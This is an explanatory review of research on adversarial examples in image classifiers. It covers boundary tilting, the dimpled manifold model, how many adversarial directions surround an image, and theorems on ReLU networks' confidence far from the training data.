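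They also trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and combined their predictions. Adversarial examples made for one member gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for examples made to fool all twelve. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the labels a network predicts near an image depend on accidents such as its starting weights.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) later tested the role of gradients directly, using images of 8s and 9s. When the gradients of two models matched more closely, the perturbations that fooled them were more similar.

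Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, perturbed images without using a network. They averaged the 3s and the 7s in MNIST, then moved each image a distance of 4 towards the average of the other class. People could still read the digits easily, though some had a faint "ghost" digit over them. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. At least some shared adversarial directions therefore come from the data, although the convolutional network was much less sensitive to this one.

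Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models, however. In another experiment, two centre pixels were altered so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and classify perfectly. Both models remained vulnerable to small perturbations, but perturbations that fooled one model didn't fool the other. Two models share adversarial examples when they have learned similar features, and moving an input off the data manifold isn't enough to make them agree.

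### Cross-sections through the input space

In 2016, David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow plotted predictions across a plane instead of along a ray. The clean image is at the centre of each plot, the horizontal axis follows an adversarial direction, and the vertical axis follows a direction perpendicular to it. Colours show the predicted class at each point. *DeepAdversaries* (2021), a paper on classifying galaxies, calls these "church window plots" because they look like stained glass.

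In *Adversarial Examples*, a set of lecture slides, Levine says that the prediction typically shifts cleanly to a wrong class on one side of the image and varies little in the perpendicular direction. He takes this as a sign that the decision boundary is mostly linear. Mądry and colleagues note that errors were rare in planes spanned by random directions.

The lack of variation along the vertical axis is weaker evidence than it looks. A random direction in hundreds of dimensions is almost parallel to any given boundary, so the boundary will usually look straight along it, even if it curves sharply in a few other directions. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) plotted four random perpendicular directions for each adversarial one. This is better than a single slice but leaves hundreds of others unexamined.

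Choosing both axes of a slice deliberately can produce almost any pattern of predictions. *Multi-attacks* (2023) started from a CIFAR-10 airplane and optimised two perturbations until the predicted classes across the slice they span formed a picture of a tortoise. The network predicted "turtle" inside the outline and "daisy" outside it. This was possible because a very large number of regions with different labels surround each image. The neat bands in the 2016 plots are real features of the planes the researchers chose, but other planes can look different.

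### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues studied how many dimensions these regions extend in by searching around each MNIST image for orthogonal perturbations that each fooled the network and had a Euclidean length of at most 5. They looked for directions that each had a large enough component along the gradient.

If the boundary is flat and lies at distance δ from the image, at most (L/δ)² mutually perpendicular perturbations of length L can reach it. Each perturbation needs a component of at least δ along the gradient, which is at least a fraction δ/L of its length. Because the perturbations are perpendicular, the squares of these fractions can add up to at most 1. With δ = 1 and L = 5, the limit is 25 perturbations.

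On a fully connected network, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. On average, 24.87 of these directions also fooled a second, deeper network. Random perturbations of length 5 within the space that the directions spanned fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. This is strong evidence against the view that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, since an attacker can combine the directions in many ways and still get a wrong answer.

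The number of directions found depends on the length of the perturbations, so it doesn't measure the dimension of the misclassified region. By the formula, doubling the length allows four times as many directions, although the region hasn't changed. If the boundary is flat, the misclassified region has as many dimensions as the input space, but the method would still find only a limited number of directions at any given length.

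A flat boundary may not account for all 44 directions, either. In the deeper network, the boundary was on average 1.64 away along the adversarial direction, and at that distance the formula gives 9 directions. The comparison is rough, because the count of 44 comes from the shallower network and a few very vulnerable images can raise an average considerably. But the difference could also arise from boundaries that curve towards the image, which would allow more directions than the formula gives.

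Tramèr and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples within the linear region that contains the original image. They found one for 93% of test images, which directly supports the linear explanation, at least in a small network. But only 17% of these examples fooled the second network, compared with 95% of those from ordinary gradient attacks.

Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, had fewer adversarial directions, with an average of 15.18, of which only 2.24 transferred. On ImageNet, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found more than 50 perpendicular adversarial directions for 30% of the images tested on Inception v3, a large convolutional network. It found fewer for the rest, so the size of the vulnerable region varies widely between images.

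The boundaries of different MNIST models were also close together. Along adversarial directions, the boundaries of two fully connected networks were on average 0.32 apart, much less than the 1.64 from the image to the first boundary. A perturbation of length 5 is therefore usually long enough to cross both. But Tramèr and colleagues measured only the distance to the first change of class, so the perturbed input could have entered other decision regions before reaching a distance of 5.

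## The view that perturbations leave the manifold but stay close to it

An adversarial example can lie off the data manifold but close to it if the decision boundary runs alongside the data. Tanay and Griffin analysed this idea for flat boundaries, and Shamir and colleagues later proposed a version with curved boundaries for deep networks. In neither version do adversarial examples have to lie in small pockets, because the region on the other side of the boundary can be huge.

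### A tilted boundary in a plane

Suppose every image of class A lies at the point (1, 0) in a plane and every image of class B lies at (−1, 0). The data vary along the horizontal axis, which serves as the manifold, and not at all along the vertical axis. A linear classifier computes the score

x·cos θ + y·sin θ

and answers A when the score is positive. The tilt θ is the angle between the horizontal axis and the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to the boundary. With θ = 0, the boundary is a vertical line halfway between the classes, at a distance of 1 from each.

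When θ is 85 degrees, the score is 0.087x + 0.996y. This is 0.087 at (1, 0) and −0.087 at (−1, 0), so the classifier still labels every image correctly. The size of the score is also the distance to the boundary, so the boundary is only 0.087 from each class, although the classes are 2 apart.

The shortest route from class A to the boundary ends at (0.992, −0.087), and more than 99% of its squared length is at right angles to the data. An attacker restricted to the horizontal axis would need to move a distance of 1, which is 11.5 times as far as the shortest route. A purely vertical move would reach the boundary at a distance of 0.0875, which is just 0.4% farther than the shortest route.

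When the input moves a distance s along the shortest path to the decision boundary, and on past it in the same direction, the score is 0.087 − s. The predicted class therefore changes only once, at s = 0.087. At s = 10 the classifier still predicts B, although the input is far from both classes.

In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018), the average distance from the training images to a flat boundary has a simple formula. For two classes of equal size it is

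½ · (distance between the two class means) · cos θ

where θ is now the tilt away from the classifier that assigns each image to the nearer class mean. In the example, a tilt of 60 degrees gives 0.5, 85 degrees gives 0.087 and 89 degrees gives 0.017.

Their 2016 paper had already defined the strength of adversarial examples using mirror images. The mirror image of (1, 0) is (0.985, −0.174), which is as far beyond the boundary as the original is in front of it. It is 0.17 from class A and 1.99 from class B, yet the classifier assigns it to B as confidently as it assigns the original to A. Tanay and Griffin define the strength as the arctangent of the ratio of these distances, 1.99/0.17, which gives 85 degrees. They prove that strength always equals the tilt when the boundary passes midway between the class means.

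If the data have no variance in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction doesn't change how any of the data are classified, so the error rate stays the same. This is still nearly true if the variance is small. With a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.000001 along the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of normally distributed data.

Linear behaviour alone isn't enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image across its boundary turned the right half grey and then the other colour, so the result belonged to the other class. The boundary was flat but not tilted, and the classifier had no adversarial examples.

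### Why a boundary might tilt

Tilting can help a classifier fit noisy training images. If one image of class A lies slightly out of place, tilting the boundary towards a direction of low variance may put that image on the correct side while barely affecting the others. But this also moves the boundary closer to all of the images.

Tanay and Griffin tested this on pairs of MNIST digits, using linear classifiers with different amounts of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With strong regularisation, the boundary was parallel to that of the nearest-mean classifier. As they weakened the penalty, the boundary tilted towards directions of low variance and eventually overfitted a few difficult training images. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so some tilt is useful and only tilt beyond that point is a symptom of overfitting.

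They then trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with weak and strong weight decay. The copy with strong weight decay had a lower test error (1.2% compared with 1.6%), and the perturbations needed to fool it were larger and made more sense to a person. Tanay and Griffin report that weight decay helps less as models become more nonlinear. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training also works by removing tilt along directions of low variance.

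### The dimpled manifold model

A single tilted plane can't stay close to a whole manifold. In the example above, an image at (10, 0) would be 0.87 from the boundary, ten times as far as an image at (1, 0). Shamir and colleagues propose that a deep network's boundary bends to stay close to the manifold everywhere.

In their model, training has two phases. In a fast clinging phase, the randomly placed initial boundary moves very close to the manifold. In a slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bulges, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

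They compare the boundary to a thin metal sheet and training to many small hammer blows. Suppose the sheet starts well above a stretch of manifold that contains both classes, so the network gives every image there the same label. The correctly labelled images need no correction, but the misclassified ones push the sheet down towards themselves. Where the sheet starts below the manifold, the misclassified images push it up. Most pushes therefore bring the sheet closer to the manifold.

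The bulges can be shallow if the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the manifold. If the score has to be 5 at each training image and rises by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary must be about 1 unit away. If it rises by 50 per unit, a distance of 0.1 is enough, and the boundary can bend much less and still separate neighbouring images of opposite classes. Shamir and colleagues argue that training tends to produce steep gradients for this reason, and the same gradients put adversarial examples close to the data.

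In their model, vast half-spaces of pseudo-images lie beyond the boundary, and the network labels these images as cats or guacamole although they look like neither. With two classes, an attack crosses the boundary once and enters one of these half-spaces, as in the tilted plane.

The model could also explain why perturbations look like noise. The direction from a cat photograph to the nearest guacamole photograph runs roughly along the manifold, while the attack moves at right angles to the manifold. A typical perpendicular direction spreads its length over all n pixel values, so each changes by about 1/√n of the total length. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.3 changes a typical value by 0.005, little more than one step of an 8-bit image. But Shamir and colleagues concede that some of the noisy appearance comes from the max norm. Attacks that use this norm, like FGSM, change background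 pixels as much as important ones, whereas Euclidean attacks concentrate on the object and its edges.

The evidence for the two phases is best in low dimensions. Shamir and colleagues trained a network with 4,000 hidden units on data from a line in a plane and from a plane in three-dimensional space. In both cases, the boundary moved close to the data within a few epochs (passes through the training set) and then developed gentle bulges.

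With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues could only measure the average distance from the test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training began, and an average can't show whether the boundary has bulges or what shape they have. They also leave transfer between networks as an open problem.

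### Attacks confined to the manifold or kept off it

Shamir and colleagues tested the directions of adversarial perturbations on real images, using the output surface of an autoencoder as the manifold. This surface had 16 dimensions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They used only two classes from CIFAR-10 (planes and cars) and two from ImageNet (goldfish and white sharks).

They ran an ordinary PGD attack, one that removed the off-manifold part of every step, and one that removed the on-manifold part. Each attack stopped when the predicted class first changed. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the resulting perturbations. Its last column gives the ratio expected if the boundary near each image were flat and its normal pointed in a random direction. This ratio is √(n/k) for n pixel values and a k-dimensional manifold.

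| Dataset | Ordinary attack | Off-manifold only | On-manifold only | On-manifold ÷ ordinary | Expected for a random flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attackers had to move 1% to 4% farther when they couldn't move along the manifold, and about four to six times as far when they couldn't move off it. The tilted plane shows the same pattern, and the measured distances are close to those a flat boundary would give. By Pythagoras, if a flat boundary is 3.64 times as far away along the manifold as by the shortest route, it should be 4.0% farther away at right angles to the manifold, which matches the value measured on MNIST. The same calculation gives 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and 1.6% for ImageNet, where the measured values are about 1.7% and 2.0%.

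But the last column shows that a randomly oriented boundary would give similar results, because most directions lead off the manifold. On MNIST and ImageNet, the attacks pointed off the manifold less than random directions would. Only CIFAR-10 had a ratio above the random value. There, each step of the on-manifold attack had a nominal length of 1.2, so the attack could have overshot the boundary by a large part of the reported distance of 1.87.

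Shamir and colleagues also split ordinary adversarial perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The whole perturbation was 3.68 times as long as its on-manifold part on MNIST, 5.59 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 times on ImageNet. The on-manifold part therefore made up about 7%, 3% and 3% of the squared length, compared with 2%, 4% and 2% for a random perturbation. The on-manifold part alone produced 8%, 4% and 2% of the shift in logits. These logit percentages add little to the length percentages, because in a nearly linear region each part of a perturbation along the gradient contributes to the shift in proportion to its squared length.

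The appearance of the two parts is more informative. In one MNIST example, the on-manifold part of a change from 8 to 2 darkened the strokes that close the two loops. In a CIFAR-10 example, it turned the grass under a plane blue, like the sea around a ship. The off-manifold parts had no such interpretation. This difference wouldn't be expected if the boundary were random, but an autoencoder can only produce image-like changes, so some of the structure probably comes from it.

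These experiments measure directions better than positions. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, which is 2, 26 and 260 times the length of the ordinary perturbations. The paper also lists mean squared errors, which would imply much smaller distances (about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9) if they are averages over pixel values. Even then, the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs would start farther from the surface than the attack moved them. So these surfaces can't show whether an adversarial photograph is closer to the true manifold than the original was.

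### A theorem for data in a flat subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that off-manifold adversarial examples must exist in one simple setting. Their network has d inputs, m hidden ReLU units and one output, whose sign decides between two classes:

N(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_m·max(0, w_m·x)

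They make these assumptions:

- All the data lie in a flat subspace, and ℓ of the d dimensions lead off it.
- The entries of each weight vector wᵢ start as random normal numbers with variance 1/d.
- Each output weight uᵢ is either 1/√m or −1/√m, chosen at random, and never changes.
- Gradient descent, or its stochastic version, trains the vectors wᵢ with the usual logistic loss.

Gradient descent changes wᵢ only by adding multiples of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts. When an input moves off the subspace, the network's output changes according to those random weights.

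From this, Melamed and colleagues derive a lower limit on the slope. If k hidden units are active at an input in the subspace, the off-manifold part of the gradient there has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half the units active and 90% of the dimensions off the manifold, the limit is 0.47.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee a change of class, because it may flatten out before the boundary. A second theorem covers this. If ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), then with high probability some perturbation at right angles to the subspace changes the predicted class, and its length is at most

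8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

Here k′ is the number of active units that push the output towards the other class. The direction of this perturbation depends only on the class the network predicts, so a single direction works for many images, and the boundary behaves rather like a tilted plane.

For inputs as large as CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072), the condition on ℓ holds for at most eight hidden units, even if every direction leads off the manifold. With a quarter of the units in k′ and 90% of the dimensions off the manifold, the theorem's bound on the perturbation's length is 48 times |N(x)|, while an input with entries of about 1 has a length of only 55. The theorem therefore guarantees perturbations that are small compared with the image only when d is very large and |N(x)| is modest. It doesn't cover deeper networks, curved manifolds, or what lies beyond the first change of class.

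Real images also don't lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues find that 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% is spread over 2,856 other directions, so training does adjust the weights in those directions, though only weakly.

The theorem and the dimpled manifold model explain the steep off-manifold gradient differently. Shamir and colleagues argue that training creates this gradient because it makes the images easier to separate. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, the gradient is left over from the initial weights. They prove that smaller initial weights or sufficiently strong L2 regularisation make the network more robust off the manifold, as this explanation would predict. It also fits Shamir and colleagues' measurements, in which adversarial perturbations pointed off the manifold about as strongly as random ones.

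### Which principal components the perturbations use

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, used principal components instead of autoencoders. He studied three networks for each of four image-classification tasks, based on CIFAR-10, the similar CINIC-10, and SVHN. For each of 10,000 images per network, he found a nearby point on the decision boundary and measured how much each principal component contributed to the perturbation.

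The components that hold 70% of the data's variance contributed less than about 1% to the perturbations. Those that hold the last 1% of the variance contributed between 40% and 80%, depending on the network and the task. The perturbations therefore lie mostly in directions in which natural images hardly vary.

Mouton computed these shares from absolute values rather than squared lengths, which gives more weight to components with tiny contributions. If one component contributes 1 and a hundred others contribute 0.1 each, the large one has half the squared length but only 9% of the sum. On CIFAR-10, the top components that hold 70% of the variance also number fewer than 98 of 3,072, since 98 hold 90% by Melamed and colleagues' count. A random perturbation would therefore also have at most about 3% of its length in these top components, and perhaps less than 1%.

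The adversarial perturbations differed most clearly from random noise in the middle components, which they used most relative to their number, whereas random noise uses all components equally. This only partly fits boundary tilting. Tilting reduces accuracy least in the directions with the lowest variance, so one might also expect the perturbations to use those directions most individually. The peak in the middle suggests that networks rely on directions in which images vary somewhat, perhaps because those directions help to separate the classes.

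Mouton also searched for the boundary only within the top few components. The resulting changes were easy to see, with parts of CIFAR-10 images blacked out or recoloured. The average distance to the boundary within these components was a much better predictor than the ordinary distance of which networks would do well on new images, averaging 28.1 compared with 5.7 on a benchmark that scores such predictions. The distance to the boundary off the manifold apparently has little to do with how well a network classifies natural images.

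### Errors on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold of their class, but that one can also find adversarial examples by searching along it. The on-manifold examples seem to be a different problem, and Stutz and colleagues regard them as generalisation errors. An image on the manifold is a natural image by definition, so misclassifying it is the kind of mistake that a test set is supposed to measure.

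Zhang and colleagues prove that if off-manifold perturbations never fool a classifier, its vulnerability is limited by its ordinary errors and by on-manifold perturbations. Suppose that no perturbation of length up to ε at right angles to the manifold fools the classifier, and that ε is small compared with the manifold's curvature. Then the share of inputs with any adversarial perturbation of length up to ε is at most the ordinary error rate plus the share with an on-manifold adversarial perturbation of length up to 2ε.

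Misclassified points can still be close to almost every input, as Gilmer and colleagues showed with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The two classes are spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, so the manifold is known exactly. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

They then searched for errors with PGD, returning the point to its own sphere after each step. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the error they found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

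Gilmer and colleagues prove that this is largely unavoidable. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10, and one in ten million still gives only 0.23. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator, so even a small cap of errors around one pole comes near most points.

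Irregular boundaries aren't needed here either. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network with quadratic units, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. After training on a million points, the ellipsoid had the wrong width along most of its 500 axes, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points because the deviations almost always cancelled out. A straight line can cross an ellipsoid at most twice, so the predicted class changes at most twice along any ray.

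Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so only one direction leads off the manifold, while photographs probably have thousands of such directions. The experiment therefore can't show how often adversarial examples of photographs lie on the manifold.

### Three meanings of "far"

In absolute terms, an adversarial example can't be far from the manifold. If the original image lies on the manifold and the attack moves it by r, the result is at most r from the manifold. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget, r is at most 1.74, and Shamir and colleagues needed only 0.30 on average.

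Whether adversarial perturbations are small compared with the distance between classes depends on the dataset. In the tilted plane, the boundary is 0.087 from the data and the classes are 2 apart, a ratio of about 4%. On MNIST, an average perturbation of 1.01 is more than a third of the 2.83 between the 4 and the 9 that Goodfellow showed, although that is a single chosen pair. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, the errors lie 0.18 away and the classes are only 0.3 apart, so the errors are close relative to distances within a class but not relative to the gap between classes. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when the classes are well separated. In such cases, the boundary is close to the data because of training, not because the classes overlap.

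In the third sense, "far" means improbable under the data distribution, and even a tiny perturbation can move an image far from the data. If the images in the tilted plane vary vertically with a standard deviation of 0.001, the classifier still labels practically all of them correctly, but the perturbation of 0.087 moves an image 87 standard deviations from the data. With a normal distribution, the probability density then falls by a factor of more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰. Mouton's results suggest that something similar happens with photographs, because a large part of each perturbation lies in directions that account for only 1% of the variance.

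Adding random noise of the same length usually makes an image about as improbable, but it rarely changes the predicted class. Not all adversarial examples have a low density, either. On the spheres, each error is exactly as probable as the correctly classified points around it, and errors are rare only because they cover so little of the surface.

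## Whether confidence keeps rising along an adversarial direction

An attack usually stops soon after it crosses a decision boundary. If networks are nearly linear, confidence in the wrong class should keep rising as the input moves further in the same direction. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence in some class must eventually approach 1 along almost every ray, although this may happen only at distances far beyond any real perturbation.

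### The ReLU theorem

The theorem concerns the inputs αx, where x is any input other than zero and α grows without limit. It makes three assumptions:

- The network is piecewise linear and has finitely many linear regions. This holds for any combination of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units, average or max pooling, and a linear output layer.
- An input can have any real values, including values that no pixel can have.
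- Within a linear region, the logit of class k is vₖ·x + aₖ, and no two classes have the same weight vector vₖ.

Then, for all x except a set of zero volume, there is a class whose confidence at αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

The proof has three steps:

1. Every linear region is convex, so the straight line between two of its points stays inside it. A ray therefore can't leave a region and return later. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must enter one that it never leaves.
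2. In this last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, a straight line in α with slope vₖ·x. The weight vectors all differ, so two classes have equal slopes only for a set of inputs with zero volume. For almost every x, one class m has the steepest slope.
3. The probability of class m is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α(vₘ − vₖ)·x + aₖ − aₘ)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Every (vₘ − vₖ)·x is positive, so the lead of class m grows in proportion to α and each exponential shrinks to 0.

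Confidence doesn't have to rise throughout the last linear region. Suppose there are two classes, and class 1's logit exceeds class 2's by 0.5α − 1 in that region. The probability of class 1 is then 0.38 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.98 at α = 10. Class 2 is ahead until α = 2, so confidence falls from 0.62 at α = 1 to 0.5 at α = 2 and then rises.

The same proof works for a ray x + s·d that starts at an image, with slopes vₖ·d instead of vₖ·x. For almost every direction d, the last region is the same for every starting image, because the difference between two images stays fixed while s grows. If images are moved far enough along such a direction, the network therefore assigns them all to a single class with confidence close to 1. That class may not be the one the attack reached first.

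The theorem doesn't strictly guarantee this for FGSM directions, because there are only finitely many of them, so they have zero volume and could all be exceptions. But an exception requires an exact tie between the two steepest slopes, which is very unlikely in a trained network. The assumption about weight vectors could also fail, for example if every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero and the logits become constant. Hein and colleagues consider such a failure hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, but they know of no way to enforce the assumption during training.

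This growth in confidence depends on the architecture. In an RBF network, which responds only near learned centres, Hein and colleagues prove that all K classes become almost equally likely far from the training data. Every class probability is within δ of 1/K once the squared distance r² to the nearest training image satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kδ))

Here γ controls how quickly the responses fade, and A is the largest total difference between two classes' output weights. With γ = 1, A = 100, ten classes and δ = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough. The ReLU theorem gives no such distance.

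### How far away high confidence begins

The theorem also allows confidence to rise and fall many times before the ray reaches the last linear region. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that the predictions of over-parameterised ReLU networks trained by gradient descent converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. This makes repeated rises and falls less likely at long distances, at least in very wide networks.

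Hein and colleagues measured the distance by multiplying all pixel values in images of uniform random noise by a growing factor α until confidence reached 99.9%. They repeated this 10,000 times for each network. A typical noise image has a Euclidean length of about 16 on MNIST and 32 on the other three datasets, which gives the distances in the table.

| Training data | Median α | Distance moved | Distance ÷ diagonal of pixel cube | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
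|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 8 | 0.3 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 867 | 15.6 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 227 | 4.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 285 | 5.1 | 99.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the distance is 130 times the length of a perturbation at the usual 8/255 budget. These rays start at noise and brighten it, so an adversarial ray could reach high confidence at a much shorter distance. Because of the large differences between datasets, we also can't predict confidence at any particular distance from the theorem alone.

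Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Yet confidence stayed high when they clipped the brightened noise to that range, so a classifier can make a confident prediction even on a rubbish input with valid pixel values. At the median α for CIFAR-10, clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1, leaving a mostly white image with scattered darker or coloured pixels.

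### Layer normalisation and transformers

The theorem requires logits that can grow without limit. Layer normalisation, which many transformers apply just before the final linear layer, makes this impossible. It takes the m activations h₁, …, hₘ for an input, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

uₖ = (hₖ − μ) / √(σ² + τ)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations and τ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The squares of the uₖ add up to mσ²/(σ² + τ), which is at most m, so the vector u can't be longer than √m however far the input moves.

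The layer then multiplies each uₖ by a learned scale cₖ and adds a learned shift. If the final layer has weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ for classes i and j, the gap between their logits is a constant plus the sum of cₖ(wᵢₖ − wⱼₖ)uₖ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum is at most

√m · |c ∘ (wᵢ − wⱼ)|

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The bound doesn't depend on the input, so confidence has a ceiling below 1.

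This ceiling may be too high to limit confidence much. Suppose m = 768, all scales are 1 and the constant is 0. If wᵢ − wⱼ has length 0.1, the largest possible gap is 2.8 and two-class confidence can't exceed 0.94. If the length is 0.5, the largest gap is 13.9 and the ceiling is 0.999999.

Confidence can also level off below the ceiling. Suppose the layers before the normalisation are piecewise linear. Far along a ray, the activations then follow a straight line q + s·p. As s grows, q becomes negligible relative to s·p, and the normalised activations u approach the normalised version of p, provided that the entries of p aren't all equal. The logits therefore approach constants that depend on the direction.

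Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, doesn't have this effect. After training, it normally uses a stored mean and variance, so it only rescales and shifts the activations by fixed amounts. The network remains piecewise linear, so the theorem still applies.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measures the average loss and the size of its gradient for Swin Transformers, a family of image classifiers, as inputs are interpolated between clean images and the same images after a PGD attack. Two models were trained for robustness, one through adversarial training and the other through a penalty on the gradient. In both, the loss and the size of its gradient rose considerably along the attack direction.

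A rising loss means the probability of the correct class is falling, which isn't the same as rising confidence in a wrong class. At a loss of 2.3, the correct class has a probability of 0.1, and the most likely wrong class could have anything from just above 0.1 to 0.9. The rising gradient doesn't show that the logits change faster, either. If there are two classes and the gap between their logits changes at a constant rate, the loss rises nine times as fast when the correct class has a probability of 0.1 as when it has 0.9. The measurements also end at the attacked image, so they can't show whether confidence levels off farther out.

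### Directions that many images share

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, plotted logits over much longer steps and for whole datasets. They used convolutional networks and looked for directions that affect many images in the same way. Their method uses the curvature of the decision boundary around a chosen target class:

1. Take every image that the network assigns to a class other than the target.
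2. Move each image to a nearby point on the boundary with the target class. For this they used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and steps towards it.
3. Calculate the second derivatives of the gap between the target's logit and the original class's logit, in directions along the boundary.
4. Average these second derivatives over the dataset, and extract a set of perpendicular directions with the average curvature along each.

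A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. Jetley and colleagues instead compared gradients at nearby points, which gives the curvature of a smoothed version of the boundary.

They then changed every image by the same amount along one of these directions and plotted the logits against the step size. The plots for whole datasets show the median logit (with the 30th and 70th percentiles), the share of images that the network assigns to the target class, and that class's median probability.

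Along the most positively curved directions, the target class's logit typically rose steadily over a wide range of step sizes, and more images moved into the target class. The logit rose nearly symmetrically when the step went the opposite way. In one CIFAR-10 example, adding or subtracting a pattern of "stray gashes" changed the prediction for a bird image to frog. Along the most negatively curved directions, steps either way moved images out of the target class. Along the flattest directions, the logits hardly changed.

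The steady rise is consistent with the view that wrong predictions are stable over long distances, but the symmetry doesn't fit a purely linear network, where a logit that rises in one direction must fall in the opposite one. A piecewise-linear network can produce a V-shaped curve with two ReLU units, since max(0, t) + max(0, −t) rises on both sides of zero. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn this because objects of the same class often appear with reversed contrast in natural images, such as a black bird and a white bird against the same blue sky. They note that MNIST networks may not show the same symmetry, because the contrast between stroke and background is fixed.

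The method partly selects for such curves. It picks directions in which the target's lead curves upwards near the boundary, and this choice alone makes some rise on at least one side likely. It doesn't guarantee that the rise continues over long distances or that different images give curves of almost the same shape, so those two findings are evidence about the networks.

These directions aren't attacks fitted to a single image, and a fitted attack could behave differently farther out. But Jetley and colleagues found that perturbations from DeepFool and FGSM have large components in the most curved directions. The networks also kept much of their accuracy when the researchers reduced the images to their components in a fairly small number of these directions. When they confined DeepFool to directions that contributed little to classification, it needed much larger perturbations.

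They also calculated DeepFool perturbations against AlexNet for 2,000 ImageNet photographs and multiplied them by factors of up to 10. Every photograph's label still changed at each factor they tried. Even at ten times its original length, the average perturbation was only about 2.4% as long as the average image. In another test, they shrank each image from 227 to 200 pixels per side and enlarged it again before classification. The original perturbations then changed only 32.75% of the labels, but perturbations ten times as long changed 97.65%.

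The correct label therefore didn't return within this range when AlexNet received the images at full resolution. But the figures don't include confidence, and they count any changed label, so one wrong class may have replaced another.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

There is also good evidence for the opposite pattern, in which confidence falls. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, it is each class's share of the training labels, so ten equally common classes would each get a probability of 10%.

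They tested this on eight datasets. The shifts included:

- corrupted CIFAR-10 images;
- sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes;
- household objects in different visual styles;
- unfamiliar subclasses of known classes;
- skin images from patients in other countries;
- blurred faces;
- Amazon reviews by different users.

Most networks were convolutional, while the one for Amazon reviews was DistilBERT, a transformer for text.

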